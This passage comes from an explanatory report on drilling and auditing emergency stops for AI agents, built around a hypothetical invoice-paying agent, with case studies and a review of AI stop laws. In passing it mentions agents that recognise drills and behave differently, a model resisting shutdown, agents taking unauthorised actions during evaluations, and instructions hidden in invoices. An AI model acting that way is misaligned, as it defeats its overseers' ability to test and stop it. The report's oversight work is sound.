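Passing tests is also a slow way to justify a low λ. To show with 95% confidence that a control develops at most one hidden fault in ten years, the company would need about 30 years of full tests without finding a fault. A plant can shorten the wait by pooling records from many similar parts. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a component so reliable that it would pass about 56 yearly tests before its first failure, but a site with 25 of them would expect to find a failure roughly every second year. Pooling works because the parts usually fail separately. It doesn't work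 the same way for 25 copies of the same stop command, because they all contain the same bug.

### Where the formulas fail for software and AI agents

The upper bound requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Drills with an AI agent often meet neither condition.

Plant engineers try to keep failure rates constant by replacing parts before they wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but it can stop working when something around it changes. The risk that the stop command will fail is low for weeks, then jumps when the company installs a new release or a security certificate expires. An average of 0.1 faults a year doesn't show these jumps.

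New versions also make old results less relevant. If version 1.4 of the stop command passes ten drills and the company then installs version 1.5, those passes are evidence about a program the company no longer runs. Some of that evidence carries over if the change is small, but the formula doesn't measure how much. The agent's model may change too, and the supplier sometimes decides when.

Drills that resemble one another are not independent. If the stop command fails to stop the second agent only when the queue is long, ten drills with a short queue will all pass. Running 59 of them in one afternoon wouldn't bring the real uncertainty down to 5%. Google had a similar problem before an outage of its Calendar service. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, reports that the company had done plenty of testing, but the tests did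 not follow the same path as real use.

A single fault can also disable several controls. Suppose the company has two controls, either of which can stop the agent, and each has λ = 0.1 and a full test once a year. If their faults are unrelated, both are broken at once for about 0.3% of the year. If 10% of their faults affect both, for example because both depend on the same login service, this rises to about 0.8%. Most of that comes from the shared faults, so a third control that used the same login service would add little protection.

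Google saw the effect in March 2020, when a change in traffic triggered an undiscovered bug in a network device. Because Google used the same model and version throughout that network, the bug caused a large regional outage. Walcer and colleagues credit a separate network with preventing a total outage. The invoice company can similarly ensure that one of its controls, such as a switch that cuts network access, works without the login service.

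An AI agent may also adapt to the drills. If it recognises them, ten passes show how it behaves in a drill but may not show how it would behave in a real emergency. This matters most for an orderly stop, which depends on the agent's cooperation.

Most of these problems make a run of passes weaker evidence than the formula implies, so the company should treat 26% after ten passes as optimistic unless it has other reasons to trust the control, such as a careful review of its code.

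### A schedule, and a test after every relevant change

Changes cause many of the faults, so it makes sense to test when something changes. Suppose the company changes the agents or something they depend on 50 times a year, and one change in 100 breaks the stop. Changes then cause an average of 0.5 hidden faults a year. With monthly drills alone, the probability of failure from these faults is 0.5 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.02. If the company tests the stop a day after every change, each fault lasts one day, and the probability falls to 0.5 × (1/365), or about 0.001. Testing the new version before it goes live is better still.

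The company can't test after a change it doesn't know about. A certificate can expire, or the bank can replace the staff who knew how to hold a batch. A regular schedule limits how long such faults stay hidden. The company can choose the interval by turning the formula around:

T = 2 × acceptable probability of failure ÷ λ.

If the company accepts a 1% chance of failure and λ is 0.1, a full test is due every 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If λ is really 0.5, the interval shrinks to two weeks. The company should start with a pessimistic guess for λ and shorten the interval if drills keep finding faults.

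The kind of change determines what the team has to test.

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New version of the agent or its model | The whole stop, including the orderly version |
| New tool, permission or payment limit | A stop while the agent is using the new power |
| New stop command, login service or server settings | Every control that depends on it, one at a time |
| New queue rules or contacts at the bank | The updated imitation bank, and a call to the new contact |
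| New engineer or duty manager on call | A drill with that person's own login and phone |

Fifty drills a year with four people each would be excessive for an invoice agent. A program can run the routine part by starting the test agents, ordering a stop and counting the actions that follow. Google runs nightly automated tests on AI agents that help repair its live systems, and uses the results to decide whether to release new versions. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, explains that these tests use recent real incidents and check whether the agent chooses exactly the right repair. The paper doesn't describe a nightly test of stopping the agents, although Google requires every agent action to be "highly interruptible". The invoice company could include a stop in a similar nightly test.

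An automated test covers only part of the procedure, because nobody has to notice an alert or find a password. The company might run it after every change, conduct a drill with people every ten weeks, and ask the bank to practise placing a hold once a year.

### Live failure tests at Netflix and Google

Some software companies go further and deliberately cause failures in systems that customers are using. Netflix created a program called Chaos Monkey in 2010, according to InfoQ (2025). It shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines that run Netflix's services. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that it ran during office hours throughout the working week, so that engineers could respond quickly. Once a month Netflix also simulated the loss of a whole region of Amazon's cloud.

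They call this practice chaos engineering, and define it as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions. They argue that the experiments need repeating because Netflix's engineers changed the live system hundreds of times a day, so confidence in old results kept falling. They experimented on the live system because no test copy reproduces it completely. The constant shutdowns also made it routine for engineers to design services that survive the loss of a machine. A company that builds its systems this way will find an emergency stop less disruptive.

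By 2019 Netflix had automated many of its experiments. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes one on the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. The platform makes this service fail for 1% of users, leaves it working for another 1%, and compares how many people in each group manage to start a video. Experiments ran only on weekdays from nine to five, and together could affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. None ran while engineers were moving traffic away from a region in trouble. The platform ended an experiment early if it detected too much harm to customers.

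A single faulty device could produce a burst of errors, so the engineers had to raise the automatic stop's error threshold substantially to avoid false alarms. The experiments could give false reassurance. In one, Netflix's system coped well when a service returned errors. In a later incident, the directory that programs use to find one another listed none of that service's machines, a kind of failure the experiment had not covered.

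Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It tests people and paperwork as well as machines. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a 2012 account of the programme, describes a yearly exercise lasting several days, in which Google disabled live systems and kept key experts from helping. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the call could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, staff who needed diesel for the generators didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

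Engineers from several teams reviewed each test beforehand, and each test had a plan for undoing it. A command centre monitored all the tests and could reverse them. DiRT still caused some accidental outages and cost Google revenue. Google excused services from testing if it already knew they would fail, and counted them as failed, but it never counted a service as passed without a test. It also tested small components continuously so the yearly exercise could focus on complicated failures involving several teams.

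Google's more recent advice applies the same thinking to stopping risky changes. Walcer and colleagues want engineers to have a "Big Red Button", a simple action that undoes or shuts down such a change, and to test recovery methods before an emergency. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage, they recall, because an engineer unplugged a desktop computer before a harmful change could spread from it, but a company can't rely on that kind of luck.

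Tests on live systems may be less common than the fame of these programmes suggests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources that covered experiments in production. This is weak evidence of what companies do, because many may not publish their methods.

The invoice company should be more cautious than Netflix, because a viewer whose video fails can press play again, while a payment may be impossible to recover. But it can borrow the idea of a small live test to find faults that its imitation bank can't reveal. On a quiet weekday morning, with the bank's agreement and nothing else in the queue, it could send one cent to another of its own accounts and ask the bank to hold the batch. If the hold fails, only one cent moves between the company's accounts, and the company has found the fault that would have let the nine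 payments through.

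## After a failed test: repair, retest and the pressure to hide the gap

The invoice company's stop drill produced four findings, including that the stop command does not end the second agent. Doyle, the engineer who gave the stop order, has two weeks to repair the command. Until it is repaired, the live agents will keep paying real suppliers with the same faulty command as their emergency stop.

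### From a failed drill to a closed finding

The company restricts the live agents on the day of the drill, before anyone knows the cause. These agents can already do more than the company can stop, so withholding new powers until the repair, as Tsipursky proposes, is not enough. The company takes away the first agent's right to start a second one, and staff email the suppliers themselves. A person also approves every payment, because five payments left the imitation bank after the stop order. To check the first restriction, someone gives the test agent the same new permissions and an invoice that lacks details, then confirms that no second agent starts. Both restrictions stay until the findings are closed.

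Other agents may have the same fault. The federal practices of October 2026 call for pausing similar agents after an incident and investigating them for parallel failures, according to the National Law Review's summary. A failed drill should get the same response. If the purchasing department relies on the same stop command, its agents need restricting too.

Doyle's first explanation is that the command reaches only one server. A test with both agents on one server rules this out, because the second agent still keeps running. The command ends only the processes on a list that someone typed before the company had a second agent. Version 1.5 instead looks for every process that runs under an agent's identity, and the release procedure now requires a check of the stop command whenever anyone adds an agent. If the analysis had ended at "someone forgot to update the list", the company would have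 sent out a reminder to be careful and had the same fault with its next agent.

The retest, like the replay after an incident, starts with the old version, which should fail again under the original conditions. Testers then run version 1.5 with the same queue and emails, and give the stop order at the same moment.

One passed retest is convincing if the command failed every time before the repair. An intermittent fault needs more retests. If a command failed in one drill in five, it would have to pass 14 retests in a row to bring the chance of an unrepaired command passing them all below 5%.

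Doyle also tests situations close to the original failure.

| Situation | Result with version 1.5 |
|---|---|
| The second agent runs on a different server | Passed |
| The second agent has started a process of its own | Passed |
| The first agent starts another agent just as the order arrives | Failed: the new agent appears after the command has finished looking |
| The payroll program runs on the same server | Passed: payroll keeps running |

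Version 1.6 blocks new processes before it looks for existing ones. Doyle repeats every test, including the ones that version 1.5 passed, because a repair can break something that worked.

Doyle can't close the finding, because the owner of an overdue repair has an interest in calling it finished. An engineer from another team reads the independent logs to check whether the second agent ended within 60 seconds, the closing condition written after the drill. The closing entry records that version 1.6 passed.

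### Accepting a remaining risk

Version 1.6 shuts down both agents, but payments already in the bank's queue still go out, and the bank still refuses to practise a hold. The finance department wants to stop approving every payment by hand, which would mean accepting that a whole batch might go out after a stop order.

At this company, the finance director should make that decision, not Doyle, because the person who accepts a risk should be answerable for the loss and have the authority to switch the agents off if the risk is too high. Even the director can accept the risk only for the company, not for staff whose wages a failed stop might delay.

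The written acceptance states which control is missing, how much its absence could cost, and when the acceptance ends. With nine payments in a batch and a limit of $10,000 each, the cost could reach $90,000 per batch. The October practices allow one risk assessment to cover several runs, which saves effort, but conditions can change while the assessment is still in use. The director's acceptance could run for 90 days, or less if the payment limit rises, the agents change or a payment goes wrong. When it ends, a person approves every payment again unless the director signs a renewal. By the end of a renewal, the gap may have lasted six months and is no longer temporary, so any further renewal should go to the board.

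### Why people soften bad results

Because the drill failed, Doyle has to make a repair, the finance department has extra work and the director has to sign for a risk. An observer could have spared them all this by writing "agent stopped at 10:20:03", which is true of the first agent.

Fear of blame tempts people to hide a failed test. In a blameless review, people explain what they saw, what they expected and why their actions made sense at the time, and the review ends in changes to the system. Critics worry that this protects careless staff. The protection should cover honest mistakes but not attempts to hide them, so it doesn't extend to an engineer who deletes a mail server's log to hide a failed test.

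Bonuses tied to passes also tempt managers to make tests easier to pass. Signing the pass conditions before the drill prevents a manager from lowering the standard afterwards, but the manager can still choose easy tests, so someone outside the team should choose some of the tests and observe them. The company could instead pay the bonus for running every planned test and closing findings on time. Managers might then record fewer findings or close them too soon, so the company would still need outside observers and an independent person to close them.

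Confident claims help companies win sales and certification. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of defence contractors claimed to comply with a US government security standard, but only 30% had passed a verified assessment. Some of the others may not have been assessed yet, so the gap doesn't prove that they made false claims, but customers have to take much of the claimed compliance on trust. Someone buying an agent with a "tested emergency stop" should ask for the test record, including the version tested and any tests that were blocked.

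Blocked tests are the easiest results to leave out, because there is no failure to explain. The board should receive a list of all planned tests of critical controls, with each test's verdict and the date it last passed. Someone who doesn't manage the agents should write the list. A board that sees "bank hold: blocked, never passed" for the third time can ask the bank's management for help, which an engineer can't easily do.

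Organisers may also stage an exercise to reassure the people who paid for a new system. Without falsifying any result, they can choose a convenient scenario and step in whenever the exercise seems unlikely to end as expected. The best-known dispute over such interference concerns an American war game.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002 the US military ran a war game that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives its purpose as assessing whether a joint task force could carry out "Rapid Decisive Operations", a new concept of warfare. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. A Blue team of 350 played the United States in a scenario set in 2007. A Red team of 90, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played an unnamed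 adversary in the Gulf. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, promised that the game would be "free play" and that Red could win.

Red struck first, with missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. According to Zenko, 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within about ten minutes. Kernan had the simulated ships refloated. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, reports that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He says they worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

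Kernan gave reporters an explanation for the losses in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the real ships taking part had to stay in training lanes near the American coast. The simulation copied their positions, which put the simulated fleet within sight of the enemy shore instead of over the horizon. The simulated ships' defences had also begun firing at commercial traffic, so the organisers switched that part of the model off. If Kernan was right, the sinking is weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

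He also had reason to restart quickly, because the transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours. He refused to let Red use chemical weapons for the same reason, since a real force would have waited for the contamination to clear and his could not. In a briefing transcribed by CNN (2002), General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended reviving destroyed units. Otherwise, he said, a soldier "killed" on the first day would sit in the desert for the next 13 days doing nothing.

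These arguments justify a reset, but not everything the controllers did next. Van Riper reports that they twice changed the rules for fighting at night, at one point allowing Blue but not Red to start ground combat. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. The controllers planned to switch off any Red air defences that survived near the route of a parachute drop. When Blue could not assemble enough force to take four islands, the controllers had the defenders of two of them surrender. When Blue could not find the Red commander, they scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper concluded that the outcome had been "preordained from at least 31 July" and that the event could count only as training.

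Kernan denied having preconceived anything, and Pace said the game was not rigged. But the command later conceded in its final report, quoted by Zenko, that its constraints on Red grew until "the end state was scripted". Van Riper was not a neutral witness. He already distrusted the concepts, and in a game the year before, controllers had credited Blue with destroying all 21 of his buried missiles although Blue never knew where they were. Still, his main charge matches what the command admitted against its own interest. Kernan didn't claim complete success, and told reporters in September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward.

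The organisers could have kept the first result and still used their 36 hours. Given the fleet's position and its disabled defences, they could have recorded its survival as inconclusive and repeated the attack later in simulation, with the ships where the Navy would have put them. They could have run the landings as a separate training exercise and listed the limits on Red in its record. Similarly, if the invoice company's stop command fails at 10:20 and the team still wants to practise recovery, an observer can cut the power to the agents and the drill can continue, but the team should still record the stop command as failed.

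### Exercise Cygnus

Britain was slower to act on the report from its Exercise Cygnus, although the report was franker. Over three days in October 2016, about 950 people from national and devolved governments, the health service and local emergency bodies worked through a simulated severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were insufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons and raised concerns about whether social care could cope if hospitals discharged many patients.

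The report was not public until the country was in a real pandemic. The Guardian published a leaked copy in May 2020, and the government released it that October.

In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the country had not learned enough from past exercises. Most of the work arising from Cygnus was still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Secrecy was therefore only part of the cause, though earlier publication would have let Parliament and local councils ask why the work had stopped. Finishing the work would still not have fully prepared Britain, because Cygnus rehearsed coping with a flu that had already spread widely. The Inquiry criticised the neglect of ways to stop a disease from spreading.

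Cygnus had found gaps, as it was meant to. Its findings needed a named owner, a deadline and someone else to check the repair, as Doyle's finding had. They also needed a rule for what happens when the owner is moved to other work. At the invoice company, the restriction on the agents gives the finance department a daily reason to ask about progress, whereas an unfinished pandemic plan inconveniences nobody until there is a pandemic.

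### Whether exercises improve later performance

Researchers have better evidence that exercises reveal gaps than that they improve people's performance in a real emergency. In a 2017 review, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues found that participants commonly reported greater knowledge and confidence after exercises, and that exercises revealed weaknesses in plans. Few studies checked whether participants responded better in a real emergency, and reported confidence is weak evidence that they would.

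Individual accounts have the same weakness. Bell, who commanded the Blue team in Millennium Challenge, told Zenko that losing his fleet was a "eureka" moment, and estimated that he set up at least 20 teams to play the adversary in his later commands. The exercise changed what he did, but nobody measured whether his forces fought better. Bell credited the change to Red's unexpected attack, which the controllers had not planned, and not to the scripted weeks that followed.

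AI exercises have so far produced the same kind of evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says its tabletops in April and June 2025 showed monitoring and response lagging well behind the capabilities of AI models. It points to the Hugging Face attack a year later as an early sign of the danger the institute had rehearsed. The institute is judging its own foresight, and a correct warning doesn't show that the exercises left participants better prepared.

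A controlled comparison would be stronger. An organisation with 20 sites could choose ten at random to hold stop drills now and have the other ten wait six months. Just before the second group starts, observers would give all 20 sites the same unannounced drill, using a scenario none of them had practised, and compare how long the two groups took to reach an effective stop. The choice should be random because the best-run sites would otherwise volunteer first. This would still measure only performance in a drill, because real emergencies are too rare to compare.

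Until someone runs such studies, the main argument for stop drills is that they find faults. The invoice company doesn't need a trial to know that its command missed the second agent, but the drill will have improved nothing unless the company repairs the command.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

A company has a good security reason to keep some results private. If it announced that its bank would not hold a queued batch, a fraudster would know to get a false invoice approved just before the next release. Staff may also speak more openly in a debrief if they don't expect their words to be made public.

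Companies also fear that a candid report will reach a court. Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence. The National Law Review article notes that the October practices don't cover privilege, and it advises companies to run investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This can protect legal advice, but in American courts it generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, so an opponent could still ask for the bank's logs. Putting a lawyer in charge may also keep the report from the engineers who need it. The article also recommends that companies decide before an incident how long they will keep evidence, since deleting logs afterwards would look much worse than the failure they record.

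Fear of court may lead a company to avoid testing altogether, but a lack of tests is a poor defence. Help Net Security explains that courts and regulators ask whether the operator took reasonable care, and the researchers it reports on want engineering evidence that a system fails safely to count as proof. A record of a failed drill, a restriction the same day and a successful retest could help the company show such care, but a record of a known failure and no action is dangerous.

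Rules can reduce the fear of reporting a little. Zhang and colleagues note that under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This principle makes it safer to send the report, but it doesn't change the facts reported.

A company can keep legal advice and engineering facts in separate documents. The lawyer's assessment of liability stays privileged, while the engineers get the full test record. The bank and any affected suppliers receive the parts they need to protect themselves. The public version gives how many planned tests received each verdict, the type of control that failed, the restriction in force and the date of the retest. It might read, "One control over queued payments is untested. A person approves every payment until it passes." This gives customers the information they need but leaves out when the batch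 is sent, which a fraudster could use. The company can add the technical detail once the repair passes its retest.

A summary still needs a publication date. When reporters asked for Van Riper's report in September 2002, Kernan said that what could be declassified eventually would be, but that he had to brief the defence secretary first. According to the National Security Archive (2024), one of its researchers requested the document in 2013, five agencies reviewed it, and the Pentagon released part of it 11 years later. The Covid-19 Inquiry proposed a much shorter timetable for civil emergency exercises in the UK, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. Because that exception is easy to stretch, someone who doesn't own the failed control should decide what to remove, give a reason for each cut and set a date for reviewing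 it.

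## Legal requirements and independent checks

The invoice company has so far decided for itself whether to hold drills and whom to tell about the results. The law may require some organisations to have a stop control, to test it, or to show the result to an outsider. These duties are separate, though people often treat them as one. A company can have a stop command that it has never tried, or test the command every month and keep the results to itself. A customer who hears that the law requires a "kill switch" may wrongly assume that somebody has checked that it works.

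### Knight Capital and automated trading

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. According to an October 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, a technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges had missed one. That server still held an old, unused function, and incoming orders switched it on. The function kept buying and selling without recording that it had already filled the orders. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

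Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, technicians looked for the cause while the servers kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started the old function on those servers too.

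The SEC found that Knight had no written procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading, so a rule to disconnect the servers first and look for the cause afterwards could have saved most of the money. A tabletop exercise might have shown that Knight had no such rule.

The SEC's market access rule of 2010 already required Knight to have controls and to review them. Under the rule, a broker that trades directly on an exchange needs automatic limits that block orders above a set amount. It must review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under this rule. However, the rule doesn't require anyone to operate the controls during the yearly review, so a firm might do much of the review on paper.

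European rules are more specific. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied to automated trading since 2018, requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. Each year the firm must assess its own systems and write a validation report. Its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior managers approve it. The firm must also stress test its systems and controls, including the kill function, without affecting live trading. One of these tests uses twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. Regulators can ask for details of the testing, but customers have no general right to see them.

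Knight needed to block new orders. A kill function that only cancelled waiting orders would have done little, because most of Knight's orders were filled immediately. At the invoice company, the nine payments stayed in a queue for 13 minutes after the order to stop, and cancelling them would have prevented the whole loss.

### Emergency exercises at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants must demonstrate their emergency plans to outside evaluators. Under the NRC's long-standing emergency planning rules for large reactors, each plant must exercise its plan every two years and hold drills to maintain key skills. It must send the NRC the scenario at least 60 days before each exercise. NRC inspectors evaluate the plant's performance, while FEMA assesses the state and local authorities that would protect people nearby. A formal critique follows, and the plant must correct any deficiencies. If the exercise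 didn't test the plan satisfactorily, the NRC can require another one.

These exercises rehearse the response to an accident, such as raising the alarm and advising the public to shelter. They don't replace tests of the reactor trip. Those tests come under the separate surveillance rules, which treat an overdue test as a failure. A company with an AI agent likewise needs evidence about both its staff and its controls.

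### Laws and bills on stopping AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. This resembles a category 1 stop in a factory, because the law covers the state the system is left in as well as how quickly it halts.

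Article 9 of the Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system to test, before selling it, that it meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. The customer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither Article 9 nor Article 14 requires the customer to hold regular stop drills. For most high-risk uses, the maker assesses its own compliance and keeps technical documents that the authorities can demand.

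An amending law of July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is probably not on the high-risk list, so the invoice company may never have to comply with Article 14.

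The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would require these companies to maintain the ability to stop inference (running a model to produce output), cut off users and shut the system down. The government could order a shutdown after a serious incident. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for violating such an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

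The bill does not require developers to test the shutdown. It provides for an audit only after the government has ordered a company to act and the company has confirmed that it did. CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could recommend drills. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that "no law guarantees" that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. The bill would make them liable if they couldn't, which would give them a reason to test the shutdown before an emergency.

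Under the bill, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This lets a company look for faults with less fear of a fine, but a company that never tests may never discover a defect, so the 30-day deadline may never start. The bill's definition of a serious incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. If a model resisted a shutdown in a drill, the company wouldn't have to report it as an incident, so the government might not hear of the problem until it happened outside a test.

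The duty to stop inference also covers only part of the stop chain, because programs that a model has already launched can keep running. The bill sets no time limit for reaching an effective stop and doesn't require anyone to count residual actions.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, lists further cosponsors from both parties up to 5 October and no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. According to The Vanguard USA, a separate Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

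### The federal practices of October 2026

The most detailed American guidance on stopping AI agents is voluntary. The NSA lists it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, dated 16 October 2026. The title uses "super intelligence" because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* explains that the two terms have the same legal definition for now. The guidance therefore also covers AI that doesn't surpass humans.

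The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to ExecutiveGov, they draw on NIST's advice on computer security incidents and its experience testing advanced models. They are mainly for AI developers and evaluators, but companies that use highly capable agents can follow them too.

Drills belong to the preparation stage, along with a scale for rating incident severity, a channel for reports from outside, and independent external auditors. National Law Review's summary gives no frequency or pass mark for the drills. The agencies also want operators to test their controls and attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming) before using them. Operators can use AI systems as attackers, but only where an attack that goes out of bounds couldn't harm critical systems. The breaches during Irregular's evaluations show why that condition matters.

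Operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failures of their controls, and monitors that stop working or are tampered with. The invoice company could rehearse a monitor failure by switching off the monitor in its test environment while the agent keeps working. If nobody notices, or if the engineer spends an hour repairing the monitor while the agent runs, the company needs a rule for how long an agent may run unmonitored.

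When an agent misbehaves, the agencies recommend stopping the affected run automatically and revoking any credentials the agent has obtained. Under Key Practice 7, operators should check that the shutdown mechanisms still work before a restart.

Outside auditors should assess the operator's controls, monitoring and incident detection. Their report can inform the senior leaders who decide whether a training run or evaluation may start, but those leaders must still sign off on the risk themselves.

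The practices define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. They also include sharing near misses with the government. The word "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do. A payment the agent makes because a fraudster hid an instruction in an invoice therefore falls outside the definition, though exceeding its payment limit on its own initiative may fall inside. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but it doesn't help the engineer who must stop the agent in either case and may not yet know which has happened.

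An executive at the security vendor Mitiga writes in TechRadar that the document neglects victims. By his count, four AI developers have disclosed roughly 30 cases since July in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations he lists was training or evaluating such an agent at the time. He also says the document's list of layers for operators to monitor omits identity systems and access tokens, which agents use to act on other companies' systems. His company sells security services to potential victims, but the gap he describes is real for a business like the invoice company, which uses an agent that somebody else trained.

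The practices are voluntary, but they could still matter in a dispute. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. A company that had never held a drill could then find it harder to buy insurance or defend itself in court.

NIST plans further guidance, including an update to its general incident response advice to cover AI. It may also use tabletop exercises to find out what that guidance should address, but its road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

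### The requirements compared

The table separates the duties under each rule. The words in quotation marks come from the rules themselves.

| Rule and status | Have a stop control | Test it | Show the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule, in force | Yes, as automatic limits that "prevent the entry of orders" above set thresholds | A review "no less frequently than annually" | The chief executive certifies the controls, and the firm keeps the records for the SEC |
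| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in force | Yes: "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders" | Yes, a yearly "self-assessment and validation process" with stress tests | Internal audit where it exists; regulators on request |
| US nuclear emergency planning rules, in force | An emergency plan; other rules cover the reactor trip | Yes: "periodic drills" and an exercise every two years | Yes, to NRC inspectors |
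| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | By the maker, "prior to their being placed on the market"; no regular drills | Technical documents that authorities can demand |
| US AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Yes: "maintain a technical capability" | No | Only after a shutdown order, by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review" |
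| US practices of October 2026, voluntary | Recommended | Recommended: "test and red-team SI control measures" | Recommended, to independent external auditors |

The AI rules focus mainly on having a stop control. Only the trading and nuclear rules require the organisation that runs the system to carry out regular checks, and only the nuclear rules routinely involve an outsider in the exercise.

### What an independent checker needs

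An outside checker's approval adds little if the company controls everything the checker sees. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, a submission from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls for outside checkers to have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. For a stop drill, these conditions imply specific requirements.

The company should first tell the checker about anything that could change the result, such as a new version of the agent, a higher payment limit or a real incident, since a report on last year's system may be of little use for judging this year's. Evidence can also be lost if notice comes late. The Mitiga executive writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach of one of its government systems, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm its model's breaches of three companies. Many organisations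 delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim that learned of a breach on day 84 would have six days to save the records, and one that learned after four months would be too late.

A checker needs more access than a tour and a slide presentation provide. They should see the written procedure, the settings and the list of planned tests, including the blocked ones, and be able to speak to the on-call engineer without a manager present. They should also choose some of the tests and when the stop order is given, because a company that chooses both can order the stop while the queue is empty.

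The checker then needs a log that the company can't edit. At the invoice company, the imitation bank and mail server could send a second copy of their logs straight to the checker's computer. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, told MeriTalk that auditors need the underlying data and records, and warned that an attacker who alters the logs can destroy the audit trail. Everpure has a commercial interest in stored copies, but a second copy also protects against an employee who wants to remove an embarrassing entry.

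Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop described a conflict between keeping an agent's prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. A drill with fictional invoices mostly avoids this conflict, because the checker can read every message without learning anything about a real supplier. After a real incident, the company may have to remove personal details before sharing the records, and someone should record what it removed.

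The checker must be free to report a bad result. The company may correct factual errors and ask the checker to delay publishing details that would help an attacker. The company shouldn't be able to change a verdict, withhold the report from the board or make the final payment depend on a pass. The contract should also let the checker tell a regulator about a serious danger that the company refuses to address.

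Few companies of the invoice company's size could afford such a checker every month. CISA (2023) recommends that outside experts regularly validate an organisation's security defences, partly to reduce the risk of "a false sense of security in existing protections". It accepts incident simulations and tabletop exercises as ways of doing so. The invoice company could hire an outsider for its yearly full test and use an engineer from another team for the rest. That engineer is less independent, but will still notice things that the control's owner has stopped seeing.

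### What a supplier's assurance leaves unproved

Suppose the supplier of the invoice agent sends its customers a certificate saying its emergency stop passed 12 monthly drills. The certificate may be accurate, and it is good evidence about how the supplier's stop command performs on the versions tested, in the supplier's own environment.

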